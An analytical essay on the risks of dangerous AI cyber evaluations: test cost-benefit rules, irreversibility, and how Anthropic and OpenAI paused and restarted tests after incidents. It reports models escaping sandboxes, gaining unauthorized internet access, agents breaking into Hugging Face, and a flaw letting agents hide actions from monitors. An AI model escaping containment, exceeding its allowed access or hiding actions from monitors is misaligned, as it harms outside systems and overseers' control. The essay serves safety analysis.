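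Testers also learn less from each extra run. Suppose that a dangerous model succeeds at a task in 2% of runs, that the developer will act on a single success, and that each run has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing severe harm. In 230 runs, testers have a 99% chance of seeing at least one success. Another 770 runs would prevent less than $50,000 of expected harm from release and add almost $800,000 of expected harm from the test. Testers who only want to know whether the model can do the task should stop at the first success. Measuring the success rate precisely enough to compare it with the next model's takes more runs, and testers should ask whether the comparison is worth the added risk.

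Risks add up across companies as well. If developers ran 350 tests in a year on models past the threshold, each with an *h* of 0.2%, the chance that at least one test did severe harm would be about even. On the same assumptions, the tests would prevent about 14 such harms, because each has a 4% chance of stopping a harmful release. That is a good trade if people can recover from the harm a test causes, but much harder to accept if they cannot.

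### Losses that nobody can undo

*L* appears on both sides of the rule, so a large *L* does not by itself count against testing. It makes the running cost less important, so the decision depends mainly on how *s* × *d* compares with *h*. If the loss has no upper bound, both sides may be infinite and cannot be compared. Even if the loss is finite but enormous, the decision depends on small differences between probabilities that nobody can measure.

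The rule also compares only two options, testing and blind release. Even with the safer test in the example, there is about a 0.12% chance of the loss, mostly from dangerous models that pass. If the loss is $1,000 million, the expected loss is $1.2 million, which a useful model might justify. If the loss were human extinction, showing that testing was less dangerous than blind release would be a poor defense of the project.

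In a 1974 paper on developing natural areas, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed why an irreversible decision needs special treatment, even from someone indifferent to risk. Suppose a dam would be worth $60 million, and the valley it would flood will turn out to be worth either $100 million or nothing, with equal probability. The valley's expected value is $50 million, so building now looks better than preserving it. But if the owners wait until they know the valley's value, they can keep it if it is worth $100 million and build the dam if it is worth nothing. Waiting is worth $80 million on average, less the cost of the delay. Building now would give up the chance to use what they learn later.

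A dangerous test can involve a similar choice. Suppose that *h* is 2% today but would be 0.2% after three months of work on the sandbox. Running the test today has an expected gain of $1 million, so it satisfies the rule. Running it later has an expected gain of $2.8 million, so the developer should wait if the delay costs less than $1.8 million and the model stays locked away in the meantime.

Arrow and Fisher's reasoning also supports testing before release. A developer cannot recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them, so it should learn all it safely can about the model beforehand. The reasoning counts against a test only when the test itself could cause something irreversible.

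In his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticized strong forms of the precautionary principle, which forbid anything that might cause serious harm until somebody shows that it is safe. He objected that such a principle gives no guidance, because inaction and regulation can also cause serious harm. A ban on dangerous AI tests, for example, might lead a company to release a model it does not understand, or leave software flaws for criminals to find first. Sunstein thought people find the principle useful only because they notice some risks and overlook others.

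Sunstein's objection is convincing against a blanket ban on dangerous tests. But he accepted special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as people also consider the downsides of those precautions. The worst outcomes of AI tests may be catastrophes of this kind, so his argument allows caution about creating a model that would need a dangerous test.

### Where people disagree about testing

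Many researchers think developers should test models because releasing them untested is worse. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues point out in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) that training can give a model skills in deception, hacking or weapons design that its developers never sought. A company that does not look for these skills cannot choose suitable safeguards. Anthropic likewise says it runs cyber evaluations before release because it does not yet know what a model can do.

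Testing Astra had two benefits. It led OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards before release, and OpenAI began reporting two previously unknown flaws that Astra found in V8 to the software's maintainers. The decision rule does not count the second benefit. However, the argument shows only that a developer should not release a model untested, not that every test is safe enough to run or that the developer should have trained the model.

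A second group would test earlier and on weaker models. Shevlane and colleagues recommend that developers study previous models and small experimental ones, forecast the results of the next training run, and then test the new model at regular intervals during training. If the results are worrying, the developer can look for the cause, change the training or build a smaller model. The safety policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* already provide for evaluations during training and for halting development when safeguards fall short.

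An early test may be worth running even when it fails the rule above. If *q* is only 1%, the test in the example costs at least $1 million and prevents $0.4 million of expected harm. But the rule counts only harm from the model under test, and an early result may also persuade the developer not to train the next one. In August, OpenAI used early tests this way when it kept its largest planned training run on hold and did smaller-scale training and evaluations first.

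Early tests are the safest way to learn about a threshold, and developers should run them before anything more dangerous. But they cannot replace later tests as long as a model can always succeed at a task its predecessor always failed, as happened on AISI's simulated network.

Others would not create models that need a dangerous test. Shevlane and colleagues strongly favor evaluation, but they also say the first line of defense is to avoid training models dangerous and misaligned enough to pose extreme risks. Even if a test is perfectly contained, the model remains as a file that somebody could steal. Yudkowsky and Soares have a further reason not to create such models, because they believe no test on weaker systems can show that a much stronger one is safe.

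OpenAI's leaders have accepted part of this position. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman wrote in late November that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. They did not propose to stop building stronger models now.

A company that wants to stop below a threshold has to know roughly where it lies, and it cannot make its competitors stop. It would also give up benefits such as the help a model gave Mozilla in patching hundreds of flaws. The case for not creating a model is therefore strongest where the possible loss has no upper bound, and weaker where people can repair the damage, as they could at Hugging Face.

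Testers who accept the need for dangerous tests may still insist on first seeing evidence that the containment very rarely fails. By the calculation used for laboratory infections, a developer would need about 100,000 attempts without an escape to support a failure rate below 1 in 33,000 per run. Two barriers could make this easier. If each fails independently once in 200 attempts, both fail together only once in 40,000. Testers could support a rate of 1 in 200 with about 600 attempts at each barrier without a failure. As with the safeguards in Fouchier's laboratory, one mistake might defeat both, so testers also have to look for anything the barriers share, such as a password or a software service.

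Sandbox testing is circular because testers have to run a new model in the sandbox to find out whether doing so is safe. The model may be better than any earlier model or human expert at finding a way out, so letting it try is the best way to check whether the sandbox will hold it.

### How Anthropic restarted its tests

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on July 23, the day it began searching its records. It also suspended higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It said it had relied largely on a single layer of defense, which was setting up the test environment correctly.

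Before Anthropic resumed internal cyber evaluations, it built a classifier that watches for attempts to escape or for unexpected internet access. When the classifier detects one, it blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also moved its high-risk cyber sandboxes to stronger isolation. It checked recent internal evaluations and found several wrong settings that models had exploited, but no resulting damage to outside systems. On September 1, some high-risk training environments were still waiting for a manual review or better monitoring, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

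Anthropic then asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to certain practices, and resumed outside evaluations on those terms. By default, the sandbox must have no internet access, and testers must verify this before each evaluation. They must monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during each run, and end any run that goes beyond its assigned targets. They must also confirm that each task is solvable. Their prompts should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than that there is no internet. If somebody has left a connection open, the instruction still applies, but the false statement may lead the model to treat real computers as part of the exercise.

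The company addresses the circularity by putting one sandbox inside another. The model first reads the sandbox's configuration and looks for weaknesses. It then tries to escape under close supervision and without internet access, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Finding a weakness this way is much better than finding it during a real evaluation. But the method depends on an outer barrier that the model has not yet tested, and on the model reporting its success.

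Anthropic still allows some outside evaluations with internet access if it and the testers can reliably detect and stop harmful runs. This exception is risky, as AISI's incident in July showed.

### OpenAI's pauses

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work before allowing it to resume. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this type of training, a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a good score. OpenAI restarted its largest planned reinforcement learning run on August 28.

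The company now requires monitoring of all training and evaluations that give tools to a model at least as capable as GPT‑5.6 Sol. It estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models. If monitoring raised the full cost of running the example test by 20%, *c* would rise from $1 million to $1.2 million. Cutting *h* from 5% to 0.2% would save $4.8 million, so monitoring would be worth its cost even if it achieved only a small part of that reduction.

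OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may overstate how well the monitoring would work in the next incident, because OpenAI improved it using lessons from this one.

It is also unclear how fast people can respond. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system finding worrying activity. Staff then have up to 30 minutes to establish that a serious alert is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they cannot. OpenAI has since built a control system that can stop a research model from producing output within 35 seconds of an order. The slow part is therefore deciding to give the order. OpenAI says it wants to automate shutdowns in severe cases.

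On September 20, a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. It fixed several previously unknown flaws they found, including one in Brotli, a data compression tool that many web programs use. OpenAI resumed training on October 1 with internet access blocked, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports.

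METR and Redwood Research had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published their findings in October. Finding and fixing flaws makes a sandbox stronger, but testers still can't tell from this how many flaws remain.

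Pausing a test lowers the risk only if the company also stops training the model and giving it to more employees. Otherwise, the company would know less about a model that was becoming more dangerous. OpenAI avoided this in September by stopping training and evaluation together.

### A safety case before a training run

On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that AI developers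 should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

OpenAI's version would require several senior managers to review the safety case, and each could veto the run. They might include the head of the research department, the head of safety and the chief scientist, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers in charge of a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

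The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some of the technical measures. Developers would keep tamper-proof records of what agents do and track how often models recognize that they are in a test. After a safety analysis, they would also have partly trained versions of a model attack the sandbox, to find weaknesses before the finished model does. This reduces the circularity described above because an earlier version is probably less capable, but a less capable version may also miss a way out that the finished model would find.

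A safety case could force a developer to justify its estimate of *h* before taking the risk. The developer would have to list what the model can reach, show that somebody has checked each barrier and explain what happens if one fails. OpenAI's guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not later use of the model, yet a dangerous evaluation needs the same kind of argument. The July break-in began in an evaluation that had less monitoring than many of the company's training runs.

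OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star." It doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unfamiliar behavior. A safety case for a new model would therefore have to rely mostly on the barriers around the model.

The reviewers in OpenAI's proposal all work for the company that wants the run to go ahead. A veto makes it easier for one worried manager to stop it, but the people who would suffer from an escape have no vote. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that, once regulation had matured, a risky training run might need approval from an outside auditor or regulator. That would protect outsiders better, provided the auditor knew enough to challenge the developer's evidence. By November 18, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from training to internal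 use, and again before release.

### Proposals for common limits

In September, OpenAI also called for international standards that would define good evidence and set minimum safeguards, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. On November 30, Altman and Brockman proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the first limit would depend on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behavior. Anews describes this as a proposal, not a standard that other companies have adopted.

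OpenAI would set the limits partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and a model that typically gives the correct next piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Developers can measure this without giving the model any tools or targets, so it carries almost none of the risk of a cyber evaluation.

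Perplexity, like other measures of how well a model predicts text, is a poor guide to the model's hacking ability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has acknowledged that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's published figures because they come from its internal code. Perplexity could help decide when to run a more direct test, but a limit based on it alone could let a dangerous model through.

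OpenAI did not say how anyone would enforce the limits or what part governments would play. A few hours earlier, Dario Amodei had proposed laws on the pace of frontier development. Anthropic had written in August that it wanted the industry to adopt a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate that pace as soon as possible.

Both companies have a commercial interest in such rules, since OpenAI says its September pause put it at a disadvantage, but the problem they describe is real. A developer that waits three months for a better sandbox may lose customers to one that does not, which raises the cost of delay in Arrow and Fisher's calculation. If every developer had to show that it met the same containment standard before a dangerous test, each would lose less business by waiting, and more of them would find waiting worthwhile.
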